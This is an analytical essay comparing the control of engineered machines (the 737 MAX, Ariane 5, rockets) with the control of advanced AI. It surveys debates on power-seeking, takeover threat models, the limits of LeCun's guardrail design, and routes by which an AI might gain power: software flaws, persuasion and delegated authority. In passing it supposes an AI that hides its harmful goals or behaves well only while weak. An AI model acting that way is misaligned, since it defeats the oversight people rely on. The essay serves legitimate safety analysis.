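The target of one in a billion comes from accident records. When regulators set it, airliners had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that a design might have about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, which left a limit of one per billion flight hours for each. The target therefore applies to a single type of failure, and it doesn't cover pilot error or bad weather.

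Nobody can check a rate of one failure in a billion hours by flying, because even 1,000 planes that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need more than three centuries to fly that long. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If a plane has two units that each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in ten has a cause that affects both units, such as a mistake in their shared design, both will fail together about once in a million hours, which is 10,000 times as often.

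The Boeing 737 MAX had a more basic weakness. Investigators found that MCAS, a system in its flight control software, relied on a single sensor, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. The sensor measured the angle at which the wing met the air, and MCAS pushed the nose down if that angle was too large. AirlineRatings explains that Boeing added MCAS so that the plane would handle like earlier 737s when its nose was too high.

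On 29 October 2018, the sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 was misaligned and read much too high. MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots brought it back up, and a few seconds after they stopped correcting, MCAS pushed it down again. This went on until the plane crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

The Indonesian investigators listed 89 findings and, as Bellamy (2019) notes, named no single cause. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *737 Max crash report finds blame* (2019), they blamed design flaws, lapses by regulators and false assumptions about how pilots would respond. According to the findings reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the crew was also overwhelmed by alerts, repeated MCAS activations and radio calls. The previous flight's crew had faced the same malfunction and landed safely after switching off the motor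 that MCAS used. But no one recorded this step in the log, so neither the mechanics nor the next crew knew about it.

MCAS was a feedback controller, like the one in the tank, but it was acting on a false reading, so each correction made the plane less safe. Of the four accidents, this one comes closest to a machine fighting its operators, although MCAS had no aim of defeating the pilots. It would have responded to that reading the same way with nobody on board, and it did nothing to stop the previous crew from switching off its motor.

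A similar malfunction brought down a 737 MAX in Ethiopia five months later, killing 157 people, and regulators grounded the planes worldwide. Boeing changed how the sensors fed information to the plane and improved the manuals and pilot training.

### Rockets

A large rocket without fins is unstable in flight, like a broom balanced on a palm. If its nose swings slightly to one side, the air pushes it further. The rocket corrects this by swivelling its engine nozzles, so that part of the thrust pushes the tail sideways. When the nozzles tilt by an angle δ, the sideways share of the thrust is sin δ, or about 1.7 per cent for one degree. The European rocket Ariane 5 lifted off with a thrust of well over 1,000 tons, so a one-degree tilt produced a sideways push of nearly 20 tons.

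The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes how Ariane 5 steered without a human pilot. An inertial reference unit measured the rocket's motion and calculated its angles and speeds. A central computer used these to steer the rocket by swivelling its nozzles. The rocket carried two such units, and if the active one failed, the computer would switch to the other.

On the rocket's first flight, on 4 June 1996, both units failed within a fraction of a second of each other, about 37 seconds after launch. Their software tried to convert a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that can't hold values above 32,767. The number was too large, so the conversion failed. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error, so the backup stopped, followed by the active unit. The central computer interpreted an error message from the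 active unit as flight data and swung the nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees from its direction of travel, and the force of the air tore it apart.

The software came from Ariane 4, whose horizontal speed early in the flight was much lower. The part that failed produced nothing useful after lift-off. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to save computing time, because they thought those values could never grow large enough to cause an error.

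The second unit protected well against random faults, such as a broken circuit, but not against a mistake in the software both units shared. The board concluded that the engineers had considered only random faults. It recommended assuming that software is faulty until the best available methods show it is correct. It also found that a ground test using simulated signals from Ariane 5's own flight path would have exposed the problem, but nobody had run one.

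One safeguard, the self-destruct system, did work. It blew up the rocket when the boosters broke away from the main stage. The debris fell on about 12 square kilometres of swamp and savanna near the launch pad, and nobody was hurt.

At many launch sites, safety officers can also order a rocket to destroy itself. They follow its position and speed, and calculate where it would land if the engines stopped at that moment. For a rocket at height h, climbing at speed u and moving sideways at speed w, the distance to that point, ignoring air resistance, is

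w × (u + √(u² + 2gh)) / g

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. At a height of 10 kilometres, with both speeds at 500 metres per second, the rocket would land about 60 kilometres further on. If that point comes too close to a town, the officer sends a signal that sets off explosives on board. Since 2017, computers on some rockets have made this decision themselves.

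The officer doesn't have to know why the rocket has strayed or which way it will turn next. The officer only has to predict how it would fall under gravity, and act before that fall would become unacceptable. This control is limited, because it can keep a rocket away from a town but can't put a satellite into orbit. It also isn't certain to work. When SpaceX's Starship went out of control on its first full test flight in April 2023, it took about 40 seconds to break up after the destruct system fired.

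### What this control relies on

Engineers know the physics of these machines well enough to calculate the effect of a rudder, a brake or a nozzle before they build it. This knowledge helps only if they apply it to the conditions the machine will meet. The designers of Ariane 5 knew its planned flight path and could have worked out that the speed value would be too large, but the project partners had agreed to leave that flight path out of the unit's specification.

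Designers also limit what a machine can do. Rails almost entirely fix a train's direction, so nobody has to predict which way it will turn. These limits can be wrong, as they were for the Dali's engine and for the Ariane units that shut themselves down, but engineers can find and change them. After Lac-Mégantic, the Canadian board asked for more physical defences because the railway's rules had not ensured that people set enough brakes.

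When calculations are uncertain, engineers test structures until they break. In 1995 Boeing bent the wings of a 777 upwards until they snapped, at 154 per cent of the greatest load it expected in service, just above the 150 per cent that regulators require. The wing of an Airbus A380 broke slightly below the required load in 2006, and Airbus strengthened it. These tests are informative because a wing cannot detect that it is being tested, so it bends on a test rig in the same way as in flight.

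Some weaknesses appear only in service. In 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air within three months of each other. Investigators put the cabin of another Comet in a water tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of repeated flights. The cabin split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, and engineers learned how quickly metal fatigue can destroy a pressurised plane. Around 1960, several airline flights in every million ended in a fatal accident, and it took decades and thousands of deaths to reach the recent rate of fewer than one in a million.

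People can learn from an accident only if someone is left to investigate it and the lessons are passed on before the next one. There were people left to investigate all four accidents, since even the worst left nearly everyone in the world unharmed. Passing on the lessons in time is harder. One crew didn't learn a vital fact from the previous crew through their plane's log, and five months after the Lion Air crash, the same software contributed to another.

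These machines also have no aims regarding their operators. The Dali's loose wire failed near a bridge by chance, whereas an enemy with access to the switchboard would have chosen that moment. When engineers multiply the failure rates of two independent parts, they assume that nothing is trying to make both fail at once, so the calculation is worthless against an adversary who is.

In 2001 hijackers seized four American airliners, and airlines responded by fitting stronger cockpit doors. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 used such a door to lock the captain out and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The one-in-a-billion target did not apply because nothing on the plane had broken.

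## What separates power from intelligence?

The Germanwings co-pilot could crash the plane because he was inside the cockpit and the captain was outside it. He didn't need to be stronger or cleverer than the captain. Power can come from position alone, and in other cases too it varies separately from intelligence:

| Case | Power | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| A rocket | Enough thrust to lift hundreds of tons | None |
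| A chess engine | Almost none | Superhuman at chess, none elsewhere |
| A head of state | Command of an army and a treasury | Ordinary, for a human |
| A superintelligence with wide access (hypothetical) | Great | Superhuman in practically every domain |

The rocket is a counterexample only to the claim that people can't control anything more powerful than themselves. The chess engine's owner can close the program in the middle of a game it is winning, so people can control something smarter than themselves in some domain. But the owner can do this because no chess move affects the computer's off switch. Someone who thinks smarter agents are uncontrollable can restrict the claim to agents that are better than people at the things control depends on, such as finding flaws in software or persuading officials, and the chess engine isn't a counterexample to that narrower claim.

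Elections, courts and officials who refuse orders keep many heads of state within limits, but some have escaped all three without superhuman intelligence. Great power is therefore already hard to control when its holder can make plans. The rocket, which can't make plans, looks like an unusually easy case.

Nobody has observed a superintelligence with wide access. How much we can learn about one from the other cases depends largely on how easily intelligence turns into power.

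### Exact definitions

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), measure an agent's intelligence by how well it does across every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count more.

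Suppose there are only three environments, each with two levers and a limit of ten pulls. One agent always pulls the left lever. The other starts by assuming it is in the simplest environment. Whenever a pull gives no reward, it switches its assumption to the simplest environment that fits everything it has seen.

| Environment | Weight | Always left | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The left lever always pays (1 bit) | 1/2 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
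| The right lever always pays (2 bits) | 1/4 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| The paying lever alternates, starting with the left (3 bits) | 1/8 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Intelligence score | | 0.56 | 0.84 |

Nobody can calculate the full measure, because no procedure finds K for every environment. The weights also depend on the programming language. Still, intelligence by this definition is a property of the agent, not of the situation it is in.

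Turner, Smith and colleagues define power the other way round in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They fix the situation, s, and average over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, which represents a goal by assigning a reward to every state. V*(s) is the most reward a perfect planner could collect starting from s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the state it is already in. If every state's reward is between 0 and 1, the factor in front keeps the result between 0 and 1 too.

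An agent stands in a corridor with n doors, each leading to a room it can never leave. If its goal gives each room a random value between 0 and 1, the best of n rooms is worth n/(n + 1) on average. The corridor's power is therefore 0.5 with one door, 0.75 with three and 0.9 with nine. Locking doors reduces this power, and if only one door is left, the agent ends up in the same room however intelligent it is.

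But the formula takes the number of doors as given. A smarter agent might find a door that the corridor's builders didn't know about, and much of the disagreement about AI is over how many such doors exist.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that if intelligence is the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, then Stalin would have to be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this conclusion because an agent doesn't keep its political office from one environment to the next, so Stalin would command nobody in most of them.

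Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, reject a clean separation between power and intelligence. They define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, and argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context, including its tools and the people around it, because an agent's performance generally doesn't carry over to a different context. They are probably right that a surgeon can't do much surgery without instruments. But the distinction is still useful for controlling an AI system, because taking away its tools is easier than taking away its skill at using them.

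### Where human power comes from

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that worries about superintelligence rest on this confusion. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) divides intelligence into capability and power, and defines power as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that power is what matters for AI's effects, and that humans owe their power to technology.

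David Chapman makes a historical argument for a similar view in *Better without AI*. He writes that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently because of cultural evolution and not because people were born smarter.

This is a good argument against assuming that intelligence automatically produces power, but Chapman overstates it. Humans used fire and spears and had settled Australia tens of thousands of years before they farmed. Chimpanzees had just as much time but accumulated very little technology. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, asks how people developed technology if not through intelligence, and concludes that intelligence is necessary for power but not sufficient. AI may not face the same long delay, because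 early humans had to invent writing and metalworking, whereas a system trained on human writing starts with a description of both.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on an AI system's power "are (and should be) external" to it, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. A system that became twice as good at chemistry overnight would still have no laboratory and no licence to sell drugs. Kapoor also told a Carnegie Endowment podcast that even capable systems need human and institutional choices to wield power in the real world. But the words "and should be" make this partly a recommendation, and a company could remove two of the external limits by giving the system a laboratory and a bank account.

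In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan lists different reasons why human abilities reach a limit. In chess the limit is computation, in medical research it is knowledge, and in writing it is intrinsic to the task. He thinks most tasks aren't like chess, so a machine that computes more wouldn't leave people far behind in them. According to oliviahelens, protein structure prediction is a counterexample, because people had stalled at about 40 per cent accuracy before the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90. It is a good example of people mistaking their own limit for a natural one. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out, so most of the necessary knowledge existed. Where that knowledge doesn't exist, someone has to do experiments to get it.

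### Humans with machines against machines alone

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is, in any useful sense, smarter than people who have AI to help them. Eight years earlier, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), released on 1 April, parodied this kind of argument with seven "proofs" that no machine will ever be larger than a human. One is that largeness has no single measure, since it could mean height, weight or girth. Another is that humans are already universally large, because anyone can stand on a chair to become taller. The fifth is that "No machine could ever be larger than that same machine and a human together."

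The parody works because a crane is larger than its driver even though the fifth premise is true. Likewise, a person with an AI system might always match or beat the system alone, even if the system is far smarter than the person. As oliviahelens puts it, the claim is approximately true by construction, because any improvement in the AI counts as an improvement in the human who uses it. But Garfinkel and colleagues don't show that superhuman machines are coming or that they would have much power.

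The comparison with size also overstates what the human adds, because a human and a chess engine together can play worse than the engine alone, whereas a human and a crane together are always larger than the crane. After Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, he promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. According to oliviahelens, the human on such a team had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess the human can hardly do better than defer to the machine, and they attribute this to the machine's speed.

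A human who teams up with a chess engine can still resign the game or close the laptop, and so keeps power while contributing no intelligence. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that power and intelligence can be separated. But the human can no longer use that power to improve the play. If overruling the engine nearly always leads to a worse move, a sensible partner will stop doing it, and the engine will choose every move.

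### Would a smarter agent want power?

Yann LeCun wrote on Twitter that equating intelligence with dominance is the main fallacy in the debate over AI and human extinction. He added that even among humans, "it's *not* the smartest among us who dominate the others". In his view, some people want to dominate because humans evolved as a social species with hierarchies. Orangutans are clever but not social, and they lack this drive. He expects AI systems to be like a politician's staff, who are often smarter than the politician but mostly don't want the job.

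The staff are a better example than the rocket of people controlling a smarter agent, because they are smarter than the boss who controls them. But they are only slightly smarter, the boss can dismiss them, and they depend on a salary and fear prison. Stalin himself became general secretary of the Communist Party in 1922, when the post seemed administrative, and used its control over appointments to defeat better-known rivals.

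LeCun is probably right that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate with it. But an agent can also seek power as a means to something else. Suppose that one of the corridor's nine doors leads to the agent being switched off. If its goal gives the rooms random values, that door is the best choice for only one goal in nine. For the other eight, the agent does better by avoiding it, even if it has no drive to survive and no hostility to people. Turner and colleagues prove more general results of this kind for perfect planners. However, the results count every goal equally, and developers don't pick goals at random. LeCun can reply that they will choose one of the goals that makes the agent accept the off switch. The dispute is then about whether training can reliably produce such a goal.

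The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, assumes that trying to take over is rational for an AI system only if the system sees a realistic chance of success. If so, limiting a system's power also weakens its reasons to seek more. But this makes good behaviour harder to interpret, because a system that behaves well with little power might behave differently with more. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* compares people who judge AI systems by how they behave under human control to King Lear, who had to decide how much of his kingdom to give each daughter before he had seen any of them rule.

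### Tigers and gorillas

People who expect intelligence to become power often start by noting that humans control tigers even though tigers are stronger. The AI researcher Stuart Russell calls a related example the gorilla problem. The ancestors of gorillas also gave rise to humans, and whether gorillas survive now depends mostly on what humans decide.

*Intelligence is adaptive control of energy* suggests that humans became powerful by getting better at controlling energy. The human body is unimpressive next to a tiger's or a whale's, but better control let people use energy from outside it, first with fire and much later with coal, oil and nuclear fission. A body runs on about 100 watts, and the average person now uses more than 20 times that from fuels and power stations. The essay also warns against equating intelligence with power, since a child is intelligent long before she controls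 a power grid.

The gorilla comparison has obvious weaknesses as evidence about AI. Gorillas didn't design humans, couldn't test them and never had an off switch. The comparison is also between whole species, whereas a single unarmed human who meets a tiger is in serious trouble, however intelligent. Carlsmith uses the idea cautiously. In a 2021 report, he wrote that creating agents much more intelligent than people is "playing with fire", but he treated this as background and based his conclusion on six premises, each with its own probability. One was that if AI systems seek power over people in harmful ways, they will end up permanently disempowering nearly everyone. He gave this a 40 per cent chance, assuming the earlier premises were true. His overall estimate for a catastrophe by 2070 was about 5 per cent, which he later raised to more than 10.

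*Precedents for the Unprecedented* argues, less cautiously, that when a much smarter and better organised agent enters a domain, it typically rebuilds the domain to suit itself, and those who were there before can't undo this. Much of that power may come from organisation rather than intelligence. Patel notes that Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, although having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, and doubts that a single AI will outthink everyone.

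For AI, the gap between a clever individual and a powerful group may be small. A reader replying to Patel points out that one AI model could run as thousands of nearly identical copies pursuing the same goals. Trevithick, by contrast, had to find partners and investors, who had their own goals.

### A chief executive in slow motion

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues that ordinary tools give people power but a superintelligence would take it from them. His *Control Inversion* (2025) lists five requirements for meaningful human control: people must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that this level of control over a superintelligence is essentially unattainable.

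The corridor makes the difference between giving and taking power fairly precise. Suppose an AI system finds nine doors where a person knew of only one. If the person chooses, or the system chooses what the person would like best, the person's expected result rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If the system chooses by its own unrelated preferences, the person's expected result stays at 0.5, however many doors there are. If it chooses against the person's preferences, the expected result falls below 0.5. So the system gives people power only if their preferences determine the choice.

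Aguirre thinks they would lose that role even if the system meant well. He imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of their growing company. During the executive's eight-hour day, the company gets through ten 40-hour working weeks. By the time the executive has read a report, it is out of date. This is the same problem as the tank with old measurements, except that the executive also understands less and less of what the reports are about.

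The analogy is persuasive about detailed decisions but less so about standing rules, such as a ban on borrowing money. An executive can set such a rule once and it still applies 50 weeks later, though someone fast and trustworthy has to enforce it. Aguirre's first requirement also seems too strict, since passengers have some control over where a taxi takes them without understanding its engine. He allows that controlled superintelligence might be technically possible in theory, through formally verified systems whose capability people extend gradually. So his claim is mainly about how companies build AI now, with competition pushing them to delegate more.

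Aguirre's earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human* (2025), separated intelligence from generality and autonomy. *Control Inversion* emphasizes autonomy, which people can restrict without making a system less intelligent.

### Routes from intelligence to power

*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* compares powerful people to keyholders. A billionaire can move a fortune because the bank's computers accept his password, while a hacker has to find a flaw in the system to do the same. The essay describes intelligence as the ability to gain privileges that nobody meant to grant. According to the essay, probably no individual has ever made a very large and sudden jump in power this way, and such jumps may become harder as people put more of the world behind locks, which did not exist when humans overtook chimpanzees.

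Software access is the route that people can close most completely. Some locks withstand any amount of intelligence. A random 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, and a billion computers that each tried a billion a second would need about 10 trillion years to try them all. But attackers rarely guess keys and instead look for a mistake in the software or a person who will hand the key over. AI agents have already gained access that nobody meant to give them. Someone who is very good at coding is also likely to be good at finding mistakes in code, so for this route, Patel seems wrong to argue that training AI systems at tasks such as coding doesn't make them much more powerful. A system with no network connection is much safer, but it can't answer email or run a business, so its owners have a reason to connect it.

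Persuasion is a harder route to block, because anyone who reads a system's output gives it a chance to influence them. Patel thinks power comes mostly from the authority and trust needed to get many people to cooperate, which makes persuasion especially important. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, a system only as good as a skilled swindler could hold a million conversations at once. People can reduce the risk by restricting what the system outputs, for example to a chemical formula that a laboratory can test, or by requiring two people to approve anything important. Neither measure solves the problem in Vinge's example of a prisoner whose captors follow his advice because it is useful.

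People disagree about how far invention could take a superintelligence. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, estimates that AI could think 10,000 times faster than people even if it took 1,000 transistor operations to match one nerve impulse. At that speed, a year's thinking takes 53 minutes. But physical processes such as cell growth wouldn't speed up, so an experiment that lasts a day would feel like a wait of 27 years. *The Power of Intelligence* questions the common assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded, since it would still have to obey physical laws. A superintelligence would also meet diminishing returns in forecasting chaotic systems, where even a billionfold better measurement extends the forecast by only about 30 steps.

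People can block an invention by withholding the materials, machines and labor needed to build it, but this works less well if some people want to build it themselves. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence would confer, including by making dangerous technologies easier to create, rather than an AI system escaping control. If a perfectly obedient system explains how to make a weapon, the person who asked gains power even though the system gains none.

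A system doesn't need to be clever to gain delegated authority, since people hand it over. This route to power should be the easiest to close because people can always legally refuse to delegate authority or take it back, but they can also give it away without noticing. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that AI systems effectively make decisions when they structure people's choices, even if humans formally keep the final say. An official who has to approve 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, and will probably approve nearly all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs, but this official already has such a job and controls very little. An employer could assign the official 20 recommendations a day, allowing 24 minutes for each, but a competitor that kept to 200 would need only a tenth as many officials.

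## Can AI be made controllable the way aircraft and rockets were?

LeCun doesn't expect people to control advanced AI by approving its decisions one at a time, as the overworked official does. He expects engineers to build the control in, as they did with jet engines. His argument appears in an interview, TIME's *Yann LeCun*, and in a news report by 21st Century Chronicle. In steps, it goes like this:

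1. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways in which a turbojet might blow up, but it takes real expertise to design a reliable one.
2. In 1930 nobody could have explained how to make turbojets safe, because nobody had invented them.
3. Engineers later made them extremely safe, through decades of testing and refinement.
4. Nobody has invented human-level AI yet, so it is no surprise that nobody can explain how to make it safe.
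5. Engineers will make it safe in the same way.

The date in step 2 is slightly wrong, since the British engineer Frank Whittle filed a patent for a turbojet in January 1930. But nobody could have learned from the patent how to make the engine last. The first mass-produced turbojet, the German Jumo 004, wore out after about 25 hours, while airliner engines now often run for more than 10,000 hours before removal.

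Step 4 is a good reply to people who treat the lack of a safe design as evidence that none can exist, but step 5 doesn't follow from it. LeCun's examples all come from technologies that turned out well, whereas engineers never found a way to make hydrogen airships safe enough. In October 1930 the British airship R101 crashed in France and its hydrogen caught fire, killing 48 of the 54 people on board. Airlines gave up hydrogen airships after the Hindenburg burned in 1937.

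LeCun also rejects the idea that a small mistake in a superintelligent system would let it escape control as soon as someone switched it on. He compares this to imagining that the builders of the first transatlantic jet would skip the tests and put a thousand people on board. Engineers developed jets in stages. The first flew in 1939 with one pilot, and jets didn't carry paying passengers across the Atlantic until 1958. LeCun made the comparison again in Seoul on 12 October 2026. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, quotes him as saying that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. He added that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no system with superhuman powers will suddenly appear and rule over people.

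This assumes that developers will go in stages. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes an older version of the argument. LeCun says there that an AI takeover would require many stupid engineering mistakes and no regard for safety, and compares it to building a car with no safety belts, no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. But carmakers sold cars without safety belts for more than half a century, and most continued until governments began requiring belts in the 1960s.

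### An AI that checks its plans before acting

LeCun also has a specific design in mind. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a Harvard lecture, describes a system that works in five steps:

1. It estimates the present state of the world from what it perceives.
2. It imagines a sequence of actions and uses a world model, a learned simulator of its surroundings, to predict the states that would follow.
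3. A task objective scores how far the last predicted state is from the goal.
4. Guardrail objectives, which the system cannot change, score how unsafe each predicted state is.
5. It searches for the sequence with the lowest total score and carries it out.

If s₀ is the present state and a₀, a₁ and so on are the actions, the system minimises

task(s_T) + guardrail(s₁) + … + guardrail(s_T), where s_(t+1) = model(s_t, a_t)

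LeCun notes that this design is the same as model predictive control, which oil refineries have used since the 1970s. A refinery's controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step, measures what happened and plans again. If the design works, and the system's guardrails and world model are good enough, people can control the system without predicting which plan it will choose.

Both can go wrong. Suppose a warehouse robot is programmed to make a delivery quickly, and its guardrail adds a penalty of 1,000 to any plan that brings it within a metre of a person.

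| Plan | Predicted time | Predicted distance to nearest person | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight down the aisle | 20 seconds | 0.2 m | 1,020 |
| Push a shelf of glassware aside | 25 seconds | 2 m | 25 |
| Go around the shelves | 35 seconds | 3 m | 35 |

The guardrail keeps the robot away from the person but doesn't cover glass, so the robot pushes the shelf. In his reply to LeCun, Muehlhauser quotes Stuart Russell's warning about this problem. If a system's objective leaves out some of the variables it can affect, the system will often push those variables to extreme values, which is bad if people care about one of them. The robot endangers the glassware without any malevolence, whereas LeCun had written that a takeover would need an AI that someone had designed to be malevolent.

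Now suppose the world model wrongly predicts that the person will step back. The first plan then appears to cost only 20, so the robot chooses it. Such errors become more dangerous as the planner considers more plans. If the model wrongly rates one in 1,000 dangerous plans as safe, a planner that considers 10,000 dangerous plans will find about ten that look safe. A smarter agent would probably have a more accurate model, but it would also consider more plans.

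LeCun partly addresses this. In his slides, the system can plan for the worst case as well as the average one, and in the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that future systems should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are. But he adds that a system unsure what an action will do should try it and learn from the result, as babies learn about gravity by throwing toys from their high chairs. A guardrail would have to stop such experiments whenever they could damage something valuable.

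A harder problem comes from how the world model makes long-range predictions. LeCun wants it to leave out unpredictable details, and he wants planning to happen at several levels, with higher levels looking further ahead in less detail. On a trip from New York to Paris, the top level plans to reach the airport and the lowest plans how to get out of the building. He puts guardrails on every level, but a harm that depends on a small detail and appears much later, like the harmless-looking email that causes trouble after a month, could get past all of them.

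LeCun told TIME that a system with hard-wired objectives "by construction" couldn't produce an output that broke the guardrails. Adding up the scores doesn't guarantee that. If the penalty for being late is 2,000, the robot will run past the person and take the penalty of 1,000 instead. Engineers can fix this by forbidding such plans outright, but that may leave the robot with no permitted plan. A warehouse robot can stop when that happens, but an aircraft in flight can't.

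He also thinks the guardrails won't be very hard to write, because the task is like writing laws for people. But people find loopholes in laws, and legislators keep closing them. Engineers could close loopholes in the guardrails only if they were able to revise them, and a clever agent might then gain something by persuading them to do so.

LeCun was more cautious in his latest account of the design, also from Seoul. He said that objective-driven systems could check safety constraints before acting, and that this would not be simple to build but engineering could solve it, according to the Chinese news report *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (金融界, 2026). His company, AMI Labs, which is working on the world models, raised $1.03 billion in 2026, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), but he warned in June that "It's not going to happen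 next year."

So his reassurance applies mainly to machines that nobody has built yet. Companies are meanwhile building agents on large language models, which his 2024 slides describe as "not controllable". His reason was that errors accumulate. If each piece of text that a model writes has a probability e of taking the answer irreversibly off course, an answer of n pieces is correct with probability

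(1 − e)^n

If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 pieces is correct 37 per cent of the time, and one of 5,000 pieces less than 1 per cent of the time. But this assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never recover from one. LeCun said in Seoul that AI can now prove mathematical theorems, and a long proof would almost never succeed if every error ruined it. Systems can go back and correct a mistake, or write many answers and pick the best. Feedback helps here for the same reason it helps in the tank. If LeCun is wrong about this, language models may be easier to control than he thought, but his own design would also be less necessary.

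### Aiming for the Moon

Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson from rockets in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fictional dialogue set in a world where people build more and more powerful rockets but have no calculus and no theory of orbits. Beth works at an institute that wants to know which way to point a rocket so that it reaches the Moon. She studies a simpler problem, how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. Alfonso, a sceptic, can't see what cannonballs have to do with real rockets, and expects engineers to deal with steering when the time comes. Beth replies that people are too confused about how rockets move to be a few repairs away from a solution, and that more powerful engines won't reduce the confusion.

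Real orbits show why guessing would be hopeless. If a rocket starts coasting horizontally at speed v, at a distance r from the centre of the Earth, the furthest distance it reaches is

R = 2 / (2/r − v²/GM) − r

where G is the gravitational constant and M the mass of the Earth. From a height of 200 kilometres, it has to start at about 10.92 kilometres per second to get as far as the Moon. If it starts just one metre per second too slowly, it falls about 4,200 kilometres short (ignoring the Moon's own pull), which is more than the Moon's diameter.

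Theory alone wasn't enough either. Newton published the laws of motion and gravity in 1687, but NASA's first six Ranger spacecraft still failed before the seventh sent back close-up pictures of the Moon in 1964. One of the six missed the Moon by more than 36,000 kilometres. The crew of Apollo 11 didn't rely on a perfect launch because they had four chances to correct their course on the way to the Moon, of which they needed only one.

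Other technologies worked before anyone had a theory of them. Thomas Newcomen built his steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot explained the limits of such engines. James Watt's governor used feedback to keep engines at a steady speed for 80 years before Maxwell worked out when governors become unstable. Some boilers exploded, and in 1865 an explosion on the steamboat Sultana killed more than 1,100 people on the Mississippi. The dialogue illustrates what happens if AI needs a theory first, as a flight to the Moon does, but it can't show that AI needs one, since steam engines didn't.

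A crude steam engine still pumps some water, whereas a rocket pointed at random goes nowhere near the Moon. Current AI systems look more like the steam engine in this respect, since people trained them without a theory and they are mostly useful. But flaws in an AI can be harder to notice than a missed Moon shot. The robot that learned to like red floors passed every test in the labyrinth, so its trainers saw no error to correct.

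### How many failures can people afford?

In the interview, LeCun praised decades of fine-tuning, and TIME's editors added a note that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. Aviation could continue because no single crash threatened more than a tiny part of humanity. Yampolskiy objects to partial safety because a superintelligence might not allow a second attempt.

The acceptable safety standard depends heavily on who is at risk. Two of the 135 Space Shuttle missions ended in disaster, killing 14 astronauts. No airline could operate with that record, but NASA could find volunteers who understood the risk. If a failed AI system could kill everyone, it would endanger people who never agreed to take that risk.

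Suppose that making AI safe takes 100 serious failures, and that each has the same small chance of being impossible to recover from. If that chance is 1 in 100, the probability of recovering from all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. If it is 1 in 10,000, the probability is 99 per cent. So LeCun and Yampolskiy could agree that engineers learn by trial and error and still disagree about whether to rely on it to make AI safe.

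The figures are invented, and the chance would not stay the same. Failures so far have been survivable, and if capability grows gradually, as LeCun expects, the early failures should also be small. Engineers could then fix most problems before the stakes become very high. This counter-reply is serious, but it has two weaknesses. A gradual increase in capability can lead to a sudden loss of control, as happens in the tank when the pushes become slightly too strong for the controller. And an agent with harmful goals might cause no small failures while it is too weak to succeed.

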